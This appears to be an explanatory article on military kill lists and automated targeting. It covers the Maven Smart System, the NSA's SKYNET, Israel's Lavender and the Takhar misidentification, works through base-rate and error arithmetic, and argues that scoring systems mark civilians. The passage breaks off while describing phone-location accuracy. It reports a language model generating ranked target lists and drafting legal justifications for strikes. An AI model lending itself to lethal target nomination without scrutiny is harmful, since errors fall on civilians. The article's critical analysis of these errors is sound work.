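# Kill lists: how automated systems can designate the wrong target, and what could prevent or correct it

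## What is a kill list, and what do automated systems add to it?

A kill list is a record of people or places that a state has approved or proposed for attack. Armed forces call it a target list. In a war between states, it may consist mostly of radar stations, bunkers, ships and headquarters. The popular name "kill list" better fits the lists of individuals that the United States and its allies kept in their counter-terrorism campaigns after 2001.

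A target goes on a kill list in two steps. A nomination is a proposal, by an analyst or by software, to attack a person or object. A designation is the decision to allow the attack. A wrong nomination harms nobody until somebody turns it into a designation, so the checks between the two steps are important for preventing harm.

There are three kinds of designation, and each depends on a different claim. When a state designates a named person, its officers must be right about what that person does, and must later identify that person correctly before striking. In a pattern-based strike, often called a signature strike, forces attack people whose names they do not know because their behaviour fits a profile. They have no identity to check, so the designation depends entirely on what they infer from that behaviour. The designation of an object, such as a building or a vehicle, depends on its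 use, which can change without anyone updating the file.

### Two lists of people

The Joint Prioritized Effects List named the people coalition forces in Afghanistan tried to capture or kill. It had 2,058 names, according to one of the American military records that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Each person was given a priority from one (highest) to four. The list supplied the intelligence for about 90 night raids a month in late 2009. Matthew Hoh, an American diplomat who resigned that year over the war, said it included bomb makers and commanders, but also financiers, people who arranged weapons transport and even public-relations people.

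In early 2009 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, Bantz John Craddock, ordered his forces to extend the list to drug producers. A German NATO general, Egon Ramms, objected that the order was illegal, and after that the coalition had to investigate each such person individually. Names could also come off the list for lack of evidence, as happened before 2009 to two Taliban commanders whom Germany had put forward in 2007.

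The Obama administration began building a database called the Disposition Matrix in 2010, and *The Washington Post* revealed it in October 2012. It combined the overlapping lists of the CIA and the Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters that runs America's most secret raids. Besides names, it held each suspect's biography, location and associates, and a plan for finding, capturing or killing them. Officials from several agencies reviewed the entries every three months, and the president had to approve any killing outside Pakistan. The same procedure also allowed pattern-based strikes on unidentified people if they appeared to be doing something like packing a vehicle with explosives.

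### From collection to strike

American doctrine describes targeting as a cycle of six phases, which begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of results. To follow a single person or building through the process, it is easier to divide it into seven steps:

1. Collection: satellites, drones, intercepted calls, informants and captured papers supply the raw material.
2. Nomination: an analyst or a program proposes a target, with a file on what it is and why it matters.
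3. Vetting: other analysts compare the file with what else they hold, lawyers consider whether the law permits an attack, and planners estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
4. Approval: a commander, or in some programmes the president, makes the designation.
5. Location: someone establishes where the target is now. For a person this often means following a selector, which is a phone number, SIM card or handset identity used as a stand-in for its owner.
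6. Strike: a crew or a launcher carries out the attack.
7. Assessment: analysts judge what the weapon hit and whether to attack again.

The last step leads back to the first. General Stanley McChrystal described the cycle used in the American campaign in Iraq as find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse. After a raid, his forces questioned prisoners and searched seized material for further targets. This is efficient when the original name was right, but a mistake can turn an innocent man's contacts into leads for the next round.

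The time available for this work varies widely. In deliberate targeting, planners know about the targets in advance and can usually work on them a day or more ahead. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody had selected in time, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel while aircraft are overhead. Somebody still has to vet and approve a dynamic target, but they have only as long as the opportunity lasts.

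### Where software now works

Militaries have used decision-support systems, programs that process data to help people make decisions, since the 1970s. Early versions followed rules that experts wrote by hand, whereas newer ones learn patterns from large collections of data (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). "AI targeting" covers several different jobs. Some systems, such as the Israeli database Lavender, rank people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Others, such as the Israeli system Gospel, combine drone footage, intercepts and surveillance data to propose buildings and infrastructure as targets. Computer-vision models detect vehicles or weapons in imagery. Other programs sort phone and message data, and large language models condense reports or answer analysts' questions.

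The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines many of these jobs on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes it from Project Maven, the wider Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Project Maven also produces image-recognition models, which feed their detections into the Smart System. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

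At the collection step, satellites produce more images than analysts can review. An executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Maven's vision models screen images first and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst is supposed to confirm or reject the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects the detection, compares the aircraft or launchers within reach by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result. Nomination, the choice of weapon and assessment all happen in the same program.

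Much of the gain comes from automating the assembly of data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. An assessment cited by CSIS, based on exercises in 2023 and 2024, found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. That result measures output and gives little indication of how often a nomination was wrong.

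Language models are the newest addition to these systems, and there is less public evidence about them. CSIS describes tools that let an analyst question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders using Maven with Anthropic's model Claude can generate target lists by category, from radar station to senior commander, and rank them by strategic importance. It adds that the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce new lists within minutes. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying *The Washington Post*, reports that Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets for the Iran campaign, with coordinates and a ranking, but that claim relies on two unnamed people familiar with the process. Military Times reports, without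 naming a source, that the model also drafts a legal justification for each strike. If that is right, software is now also involved in vetting, where lawyers are meant to check the nomination. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input at the time, as some anti-radar missiles have done for decades. A decision-support system finds, scores or ranks possible targets and leaves the decision to people. Some products are near the border between the two, such as the modules Ukrainian firms sell that let a drone finish its attack if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Wood and colleagues argue that the main question about an autonomous weapon of limited scope is whether it works reliably, while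 software that nominates targets adds the danger that people hand over the judgement about whom to kill while formally keeping it. They also point out that a program used only for intelligence can make the same mistake as one that nominates targets. A mislabelled lorry may get its driver killed if it is on a list of nominations, whereas in a background report the error is a nuisance.

### The present scale

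The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM counted more than 1,250 targets in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so either the strikes slowed sharply on the second day or the early counts were imprecise.

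Later totals are firmer. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports approximately 6,000 targets in the first 13 days. CENTCOM had counted more than 11,000 by 28 March and more than 13,000 by 6 April. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, says the campaign reached 13,000 by the one-month mark, which is about a week too early. The U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) gives the period as 38 days, or roughly 340 targets a day. It also reports that 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, which appeared when aircraft were already in the air. That left little time to vet nearly a third of the targets.

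Those numbers cover only the fighting up to the April ceasefire. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) records that hostilities were continuing at the end of June. Singh's *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that American forces reached that point on 23 July. The total for the year must therefore be higher than 13,000. Also in July, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, CENTCOM's commander told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of designated targets.

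CENTCOM's fact sheets describe the targets as command centres, missile sites, ships, weapons bunkers and other objects. The campaign was largely against places and objects rather than people, though the first day's strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The counts do not separate targets that software proposed from those that analysts already had on file, so they show how fast the whole system ran but not how much of the list Maven generated.

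### Three errors and some arithmetic

A designation, or the strike that follows it, can go wrong in three ways. An error of status is mistaking a civilian for a fighter, or a civilian building for a military one. An error of identity is attaching a real fighter's record to somebody else, perhaps because two men share a name or a phone has changed hands. An error of place or time is striking the wrong place, or striking the right place after the target has left or the building has changed its use. The strike on the school at Minab in southern Iran, on the first day of the war, was an error of this third kind if the preliminary assessment that Klare describes is correct, since American intelligence maps did not show that the former military site had become a school.

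Errors of status are the easiest to count, at least in theory. In an example with invented figures, a program scores 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and marks everyone who scores above a chosen threshold.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighters | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of fighters in the population examined, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. The 49 civilians the program marks are false positives. The false-positive rate is the share of examined civilians whom the program marks, here 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of marked people who are fighters, here 18 out of 67, or about 27 per cent.

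A false-positive rate of 5 per cent means that the program wrongly marks one civilian in twenty. Nearly three in four of its nominations are mistakes, because civilians far outnumber fighters in this population. The two figures are easy to confuse, which can make the program seem more reliable than it is. Overall accuracy is misleading too. The program classifies 949 of the 1,000 people correctly, about 95 per cent, but a program that never marked anybody would be right about 98 per cent of them.

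Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the program might mark only 14 fighters and 10 civilians. The false-positive rate falls to about 1 per cent and precision rises to 58 per cent, but the program now misses six fighters instead of two. Commanders choose where to set the threshold, and a commander who wants more targets can lower it without changing the software or the people it scores.

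## How does a scoring system mark a civilian as a fighter?

A scoring system starts with people whom an intelligence service already regards as fighters. It finds what their phone records, contacts and movements have in common, then scores everyone else by how closely they match that pattern. A civilian who travels, makes calls or changes phones the way those people do can therefore get a high score, even if nobody has evidence that he did anything hostile.

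Some details of two such systems are public. The American National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, described SKYNET and its test results in its own slides, which are the better source on how often the scores were wrong. Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to journalists, and their account, which the Israeli military disputes, includes more about how people used the scores.

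### How SKYNET worked

The Intercept (2015) published the SKYNET slides from documents Edward Snowden leaked. The fullest set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes a search for the couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The NSA had good reason to look for them, since the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier's phone.

The analysts had a handful of couriers' selectors and wanted to find other people who used their phones similarly. They searched about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The number of people is unknown because some own several SIM cards and others share one, though press accounts often report it as 55 million.

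The analysts used metadata, which records which phone contacted which, when and where, but not what anyone said. From this they calculated 80 features for the selectors. A second presentation, which The Intercept also obtained, gives examples of what they looked for: trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight journeys, visits to airports, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and phones that only received calls. The known couriers travelled more than the typical Pakistani phone user. The analysts avoided call chaining, which means following the contacts of a known suspect, so a phone could score highly without ever having contacted a courier or been contacted by one.

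The first method averaged the couriers' features to get a typical courier and scored every selector by its distance from that average. At the threshold where it found half of the couriers, it also wrongly marked 20 per cent of ordinary selectors, or 43 per cent if it used only the features for outgoing activity.

They then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts selectors by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone made more than a certain number of overnight trips. The trees learn from different random parts of the data, so they tend to make different mistakes. A selector's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

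The analysts tested the forest on seven known pairs of phone number and SIM identity. They trained it on six pairs, checked how highly it scored the seventh, and repeated this until each pair had been left out once. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that none belonged to a target. At the threshold where the forest missed half of the couriers, it wrongly marked 0.18 per cent of the random selectors.

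For a later version, the analysts added more examples to the training data. They searched the NSA's own intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers they found, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns (the slide's word). The false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, again with half of the couriers missed.

### How much the test can support

Both rates come from very small numbers. The false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent is eight selectors out of 100,000, and another random sample of that size could easily have produced four or fifteen. Seven couriers are also too few to measure the miss rate. Finding three or four of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 10 and 90 per cent.

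When the test became public, Patrick Ball, the director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and its validation inadequate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports another objection, that the analysts' estimate of the model's accuracy was worthless if they tested it on the same records they had trained it on.

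According to the slides, the analysts held back each courier from training before testing on it, which answers half of that objection. They did not state whether the 100,000 random selectors they used to train the forest to recognise ordinary phones were the same ones they later used to count false alarms. If they were, the forest had already been trained to classify those phones as innocent, and it would have marked a larger share of the other 55 million than of those 100,000.

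The assumption that every random selector was innocent matters much less. If 1,000 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would include about two of them. At most, one or two of the eight false alarms would then be correctly flagged couriers.

The extra examples are a bigger problem. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) point out in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that terrorists leave varied and irregular traces, so a model needs many examples to learn from, and the more features it uses, the more examples it needs. With 80 features and seven couriers, some patterns will fit by chance. Suspects from watch lists could serve as more examples, but Verhelst and colleagues warn that these lists contain many innocent people, whose characteristics the model would learn as signs of guilt. The NSA's extra examples had the same weakness, because a phone number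 in a report that contains the word "courier" may belong to somebody a courier called. The analysts also built their existing idea of a courier into the examples by keeping only the numbers with interesting travel patterns.

In the NSA's results for all 55 million selectors, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already under surveillance, where chance alone would have produced fewer than one. Six of the top 100 were, which is 46 times the chance rate. The forest was clearly better than chance at finding phones that already interested the NSA, but these were not necessarily couriers' phones. According to The Intercept, the part of the list visible on the slide included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and somebody described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the improvement over chance may also be circular, because numbers that appear in NSA reports are more likely to be under surveillance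 already.

The mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the held-back couriers are nearer the top of the list, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 after the analysts added the new examples. With seven couriers, that difference is too small to mean much, but it is a reason not to treat the 0.008 per cent as a simple improvement.

### The base-rate sum

Even if both error rates were exactly right, most of the phones above the threshold would belong to innocent people. Of 55 million selectors, 0.18 per cent is 99,000, and the later version's 0.008 per cent is 4,400. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and Popular Science both correctly attach the figure of 99,000 to the 0.18 per cent rate.

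Precision also depends on the base rate, and nobody outside al-Qaeda knew how many couriers there were. The table shows the precision for three guesses at that number, assuming that each courier has one phone and that the program finds half of them.

| Couriers in Pakistan | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
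| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

If there are 1,000 couriers, the first version marks about 200 phones for every courier it finds, and the later version marks about ten. For half of the marked phones to belong to couriers, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000. A test on 100,000 random selectors could not establish a rate that low, because it would produce less than one false alarm on average.

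The analysts could work down from the top of the ranking, where precision is normally higher, instead of treating everyone above this threshold alike. Their slides focus on the top 100 and the top 500. The calculation shows what would happen if somebody used the whole marked group as a target list, but it does not give the error rate among the phones the NSA followed up.

### Ahmad Zaidan's score

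The one person the slides name as a success is Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, whom the NSA labelled a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood. The highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was probably his. The same slide records that he worked for Al Jazeera. He was the network's Islamabad bureau chief, and he had interviewed bin Laden in person and received several of his taped messages. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation.

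Zaidan's job is enough to explain his score, even if he had no secret role. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda and the Taliban travels to the cities where their members are and deals with people who are careful with their phones. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan a first-class journalist and said that any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would look suspect by that standard. Files from bin Laden's house support this. In 2010 bin Laden discussed Zaidan's questions for a documentary and worried that somebody might be tracking Zaidan by satellite or with a hidden chip.

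The American government probably suspected Zaidan before SKYNET scored him. The slide gives his number from the terrorist watch list, so the government already had a file on him. That makes the match weaker evidence, because the file and the score may both have come from the same contacts and journeys. An analyst who saw the two agree could have counted the same information twice. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept what the listing was based on, and Zaidan later sued the government.

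No public document shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites Martin Robbins of *The Guardian*, who questioned whether and how the programme's results reached targeting decisions. According to the article, metadata analysis was more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. The death toll also suggests this. Popular Science puts deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 phones that the programme's first version would have marked wrongly.

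Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Phone records evidently contributed to some strikes, even if no single score decided them. SKYNET was probably used before or at nomination, to give analysts new phones to watch. What happened next depended on how carefully somebody checked.

### Lavender, as six officers described it

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the main account of the Israeli system, relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting. They said Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learnt the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives and looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population.

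The best-known examples of these characteristics are belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These examples come from a 2021 book about a hypothetical "target machine", not from the six officers. Human Rights Watch names the book's author as Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, when the book came out. Lavender may have used these characteristics, but nobody has confirmed it.

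If the system treated frequent changes of phone and address as signs that someone was a fighter, the war would have made those signs much less reliable. In peacetime, a man who keeps changing his phone and address may be hiding. But in October 2023 the Israeli military told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours, and one officer said that Palestinians constantly change phones in war, losing them or giving them to a friend or a wife. A system trained on pre-war data could mistake displaced people for people in hiding.

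The training examples were also doubtful. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said it included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence (rescue) workers, whom he did not consider militants. He saw that this would also harm people outside the training data, because the system would learn to treat the way these employees communicated as a sign of militancy and then flag other civilians who communicated in the same way. The officers reported that Lavender did wrongly mark police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives.

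Commanders could change the threshold. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, under constant pressure from above to produce more. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broader definition, the system began to flag civil defence staff and police officers. The 37,000 figure therefore depended partly on the army's choices and is not an estimate of how many fighters Hamas had.

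### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this description in its reply to *The Guardian*. It said it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described what the officers called a system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on the military operatives of terrorist organisations, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law. In a later statement quoted by Ynetnews, the military said such tools had made a human-led process more accurate.

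Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had already said in public. In February 2023 the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom the press could name only as Colonel Yoav, lectured at Tel Aviv University. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him on a system that locates "dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said the method was to take the known group, calculate its close circle of personal connections and the relevant features, and rank the results. He said that new digital methods had helped to produce 200 new targets during the ten days of fighting in May 2021. He also insisted that people made the final decisions.

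There is evidence beyond anonymous sources that Israel has a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, but the reports of its use in the war after October 2023 depend on such sources. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, but only one said that the training data included civil defence workers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military gives access to its systems.

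Elliott argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the two accounts are largely compatible. He thinks the military describes what the tool was for and how the procedure should work, while the officers describe how people used it in the first weeks of the war, when by B.'s account the check took about 20 seconds. A former military lawyer replied under the article that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed and that Elliott had trusted them too readily. That is a fair warning about the details, but it applies less to the general design, which Colonel Yoav had described under his own rank.

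### Learning from fighters without confirmed civilians

An intelligence service usually has a list of people it believes to be fighters. It rarely has a list of people it has confirmed to be civilians. Positive-unlabelled learning is a technique for this situation, and works as follows:

1. Give a label to every known member of the armed group.
2. Leave everybody else unlabelled. This group consists mostly of civilians but also contains the members whom nobody has discovered.
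3. Train an ordinary classifier to distinguish labelled people from unlabelled ones. For a person with features x, it estimates the probability that he has a label.
4. Estimate c, the share of all members who have labels.
5. Divide the first number by the second to get the probability that he is a member.

The formula is:

P(member | x) = P(labelled | x) ÷ c

The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that only members have labels, so a person is labelled only if he is a member and the service has discovered him. P(labelled | x) therefore equals P(member | x) multiplied by the chance that the service discovers a member with features x. The second assumption is that this chance is the same for every member. It is then a constant, c, and dividing both sides by c gives P(member | x) = P(labelled | x) / c.

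Suppose the service knows one member in five, so c is 0.2. If the classifier finds that 10 per cent of people with a certain profile have labels, the formula gives a 50 per cent probability of membership (0.1 ÷ 0.2). That would be correct if the known members were a random fifth of all members. They almost never are, because services discover the people who are easiest to find or whom they were already looking for.

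In an invented example, an armed group has 10,000 members in a population of 100,000. One member in ten has a label, so c is 0.1, but the service has found members who change phones often much more easily than other members.

| | People | Members | Labelled members | True share of members | Program's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Change phones often | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 50% |
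| Keep the same phone | 90,000 | 9,000 | 500 | 10% | 5.6% |

People who change phones are no more likely to be members than anybody else, but the program puts their probability at 50 per cent, because 5 per cent of them have labels and 0.05 ÷ 0.1 is 0.5. With a threshold of 40 per cent, it would mark all 10,000 of them, including 9,000 civilians, and miss every member who kept his phone. Checking the total would not expose the problem, because the estimates for the whole population add up to 10,000 members, which is correct.

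The other assumption fails when labels are wrong. Suppose the service labels 100 of 1,000 civil defence workers as members, and all 1,000 have similar call patterns. The classifier learns that 10 per cent of people with this pattern are labelled. With c still at 0.1, the formula gives all 1,000 workers a 100 per cent probability of being members. This is an extreme case of what the officer who had worked with Lavender's training team feared.

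Sources disagree about whether Lavender used this technique. Human Rights Watch says the tool in Colonel Yoav's lecture used it, and believes that tool was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. Elliott calls Lavender an example of "supervised classification", in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds those who fit. Supervised learning, in the usual sense, needs confirmed examples of both civilians and fighters. Human Rights Watch has better evidence because it relies on a technical presentation by the unit that built such a tool, but it infers the link between that tool and Lavender.

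Dividing every score by the same c does not change anyone's place in the ranking, so commanders who take the top 37,000 get the same people with or without the correction. SKYNET's analysts skipped the correction and treated their random selectors as innocent. With any of these methods, a civilian who resembles the labelled examples ranks near the top, and the result depends on how the service chose those examples.

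### The "10 per cent error"

The most quoted figure about Lavender is that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. +972 Magazine reports that intelligence personnel arrived at this figure about two weeks into the war by manually checking a random sample of "several hundred" of Lavender's targets, and that the army then approved the system for general use. The checkers belonged to the organisation that wanted to use the system, and the army has not published the sample, the method or the result.

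The 10 per cent is a share of the people the system marked, so it implies a precision of 90 per cent. Of 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 would be mistakes. If the system scored all 2.3 million residents, its false-positive rate was about 0.16 per cent, close to SKYNET's 0.18 per cent. Its precision was much higher than SKYNET's because the base rate was higher, with tens of thousands of fighters among 2.3 million people, compared with perhaps a thousand couriers among 55 million phones.

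The sample size limits the figure's precision. If the checkers examined 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. The true error rate could be anywhere from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, which is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000. A larger sample would narrow the range but would not correct mistakes in the checking itself. If the checkers consulted the same intelligence files that had produced the score, a false entry would have misled them too.

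The result also holds only for the threshold at which the army drew the sample. Suppose that 90 per cent of the first 30,000 people were correctly identified, and that a lower threshold added 7,000 more, of whom only 60 per cent were. Officers who kept quoting the original 10 per cent error rate would expect 3,700 mistakes in the longer list, but it would contain 5,800.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine says in one passage that they checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including police and ministries. A civil defence worker on a Hamas payroll would count as affiliated with Hamas without being a member of its military wing.

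### Affiliation and lawful targets

In its own statement, the Israeli military uses the narrower standard, under which two groups are lawful targets: members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who take a direct part in hostilities. Some people connected to Hamas fit neither description. One of the officers was troubled by cases such as a man who draws no salary from Hamas but helps it with all sorts of things, or a man who used to belong but has left. A score from 1 to 100 measures how much such people resemble the examples, which does not settle whether they may be attacked. Whoever chose the examples had already decided which kinds of connection count.

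Just Security argues, in discussing SKYNET, that being a "terrorist" or a member of a suspect network does not by itself make a person targetable, and that direct participation in hostilities depends largely on what the individual does. Metadata mostly show whom a person contacts and where he goes. A fighter's brother, his doctor and a reporter may all call him as often as his commander does. Just Security warns that if analysts come to rely on such data, association could in practice replace conduct as the test. Even a perfect version of SKYNET would only have identified couriers, and someone would still have had to decide whether carrying messages made each of them a lawful target.

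For Lavender, the definition of a correct target could matter more than the reported error rate. If the check counted affiliation, 33,300 of the 37,000 people listed, or 90 per cent, would have been classed as correct. If one in ten of those were clerks, rescue workers or former members who took no part in the fighting, the number of civilians on the list would rise from about 3,700 to about 7,000, and the reported accuracy would still be 90 per cent.

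## How can a strike reach the wrong person or the wrong building?

Even when a person or building was rightly designated, a strike can kill the wrong people because of an error of identity, place or time. These errors add to those a scoring system makes about people's status.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of the people an armed force designates really are fighters. It attaches the record to the right man 90 per cent of the time, and it has his location right at the moment of impact 85 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, which means that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the three chances multiply:

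0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.6885

About 69 per cent of the strikes reach the intended fighter. The rest go wrong, although the least reliable of the three steps fails only 15 per cent of the time. This figure does not count harm to bystanders. A strike may hit the right man at home and also kill his family, or hit an empty field because the location was wrong.

In practice the errors are seldom independent, so with these three rates the share of strikes that succeed could be anywhere from 65 to 85 per cent. It is 85 per cent if every case that fails at another step also fails on location, and 65 per cent if no two errors fall on the same case, because the error rates then add up to 35 per cent.

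Adding reviewers helps much less when they all rely on the same record. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80 per cent of the wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8 per cent of the wrong targets get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all read the same faulty file and miss the same mistakes, 20 per cent get past them, which is 25 times as many.

### The wrong man in Takhar

On 2 September 2010, American aircraft attacked a convoy of cars in Takhar, a province in north-eastern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. The NATO-led coalition announced that it had hit Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy "shadow governor" of the province. But the people in the cars were campaigning for a parliamentary candidate, and the man the Americans had been following was one of them, Zabet Amanullah.

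*The Takhar Attack* (2011), Kate Clark's report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, is the fullest account of the strike. Clark interviewed survivors, relatives and the American special-operations unit behind the strike, which still maintained that it had killed the right man. Amin, the intended target, was correctly listed as a Taliban commander. Amanullah, the man killed, had fought for the Taliban in the 1990s but had left the movement, and by 2010 he was living openly in Kabul.

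According to the unit, information from a detainee first led the analysts to Amin, a relative of the detainee. They monitored mobile phones to map the people around Amin. He had been calling a number in Kabul, and the analysts came to believe that its SIM card had passed to Amin himself. The user of that phone called himself Zabet Amanullah, which the analysts decided was an alias.

A much simpler explanation was that the phone belonged to a man named Zabet Amanullah, whom Amin had called. But once the analysts had attached the selector to Amin, they recorded everything they learnt from it in the wrong man's file. They even treated the name, which should have exposed the mistake, as a further detail about Amin. When Clark asked the unit about the real Amanullah, its members replied that they had been tracking the phones, not a name.

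General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition, later told the American programme *Frontline* that there was no question about who the man was, because his forces had watched him for days. That surveillance tracked the user of the phone but could not establish that he was Amin, and more hours of it would only have produced more observations of Amanullah. Someone could have tested the identification by asking about the name in Kabul, where plenty of people knew him, and Clark criticises the analysts for not making such basic background checks.

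In March 2011 Michael Semple, a researcher with long experience of the Taliban, found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him. The coalition did not accept that it had confused two men. This is still the clearest public case of mistaken identity in a targeted strike, partly because the unit explained its reasoning, while outsiders usually see only the dead and a press release.

Human Rights Watch points out that any strike that relies on a phone to identify a person has this weakness. Fighters make it worse by deliberately swapping SIM cards, though the man in Takhar had not done this.

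### A list of exam candidates

An analyst can also have the right person and misread the evidence in that person's file. The Associated Press reported such a case in February 2025, from an Israeli intelligence officer who had used AI systems in targeting. He had found a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 school students due to sit an exam in one part of Gaza, but the system had treated it as a list of potential militants.

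The officer said that the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in those people's files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed. He also said that a program translating calls into Hebrew had confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and the grip on a rocket launcher's tube. The person who checked the translation missed the error at first. Such a mistake could have made people who talked about money appear to be talking about weapons.

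The account comes from one unnamed man, and he described near misses, not strikes. But it shows how one misread document can put the same false evidence into many files. An analyst who then saw several "suspects" on the same list might take this as confirmation that they belonged to a group.

### Where the phone is and where the man is

Where's Daddy is an Israeli tool that tracks people already marked as targets and alerts an operator when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. Most of what is known about its use comes from the officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine. They said the army preferred to attack men at home because they were easier to find there.

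The tool follows phones, which are commonly located in one of two ways. The first uses the towers a phone can connect to. In second-generation networks, the kind Gaza had, a tower measures how long the phone's signal takes to arrive, in steps that correspond to about 550 metres, so one tower can only place the phone in a broad band around itself. Comparing several towers narrows the area, but in a city an error of 100 metres or more is still common. A circle with a radius of 100 metres covers about three hectares. At the Gaza Strip's average pre-war density of roughly 6,300 people per square kilometre, about 200 people lived in an area that size, and far more did in the crowded parts of its cities.

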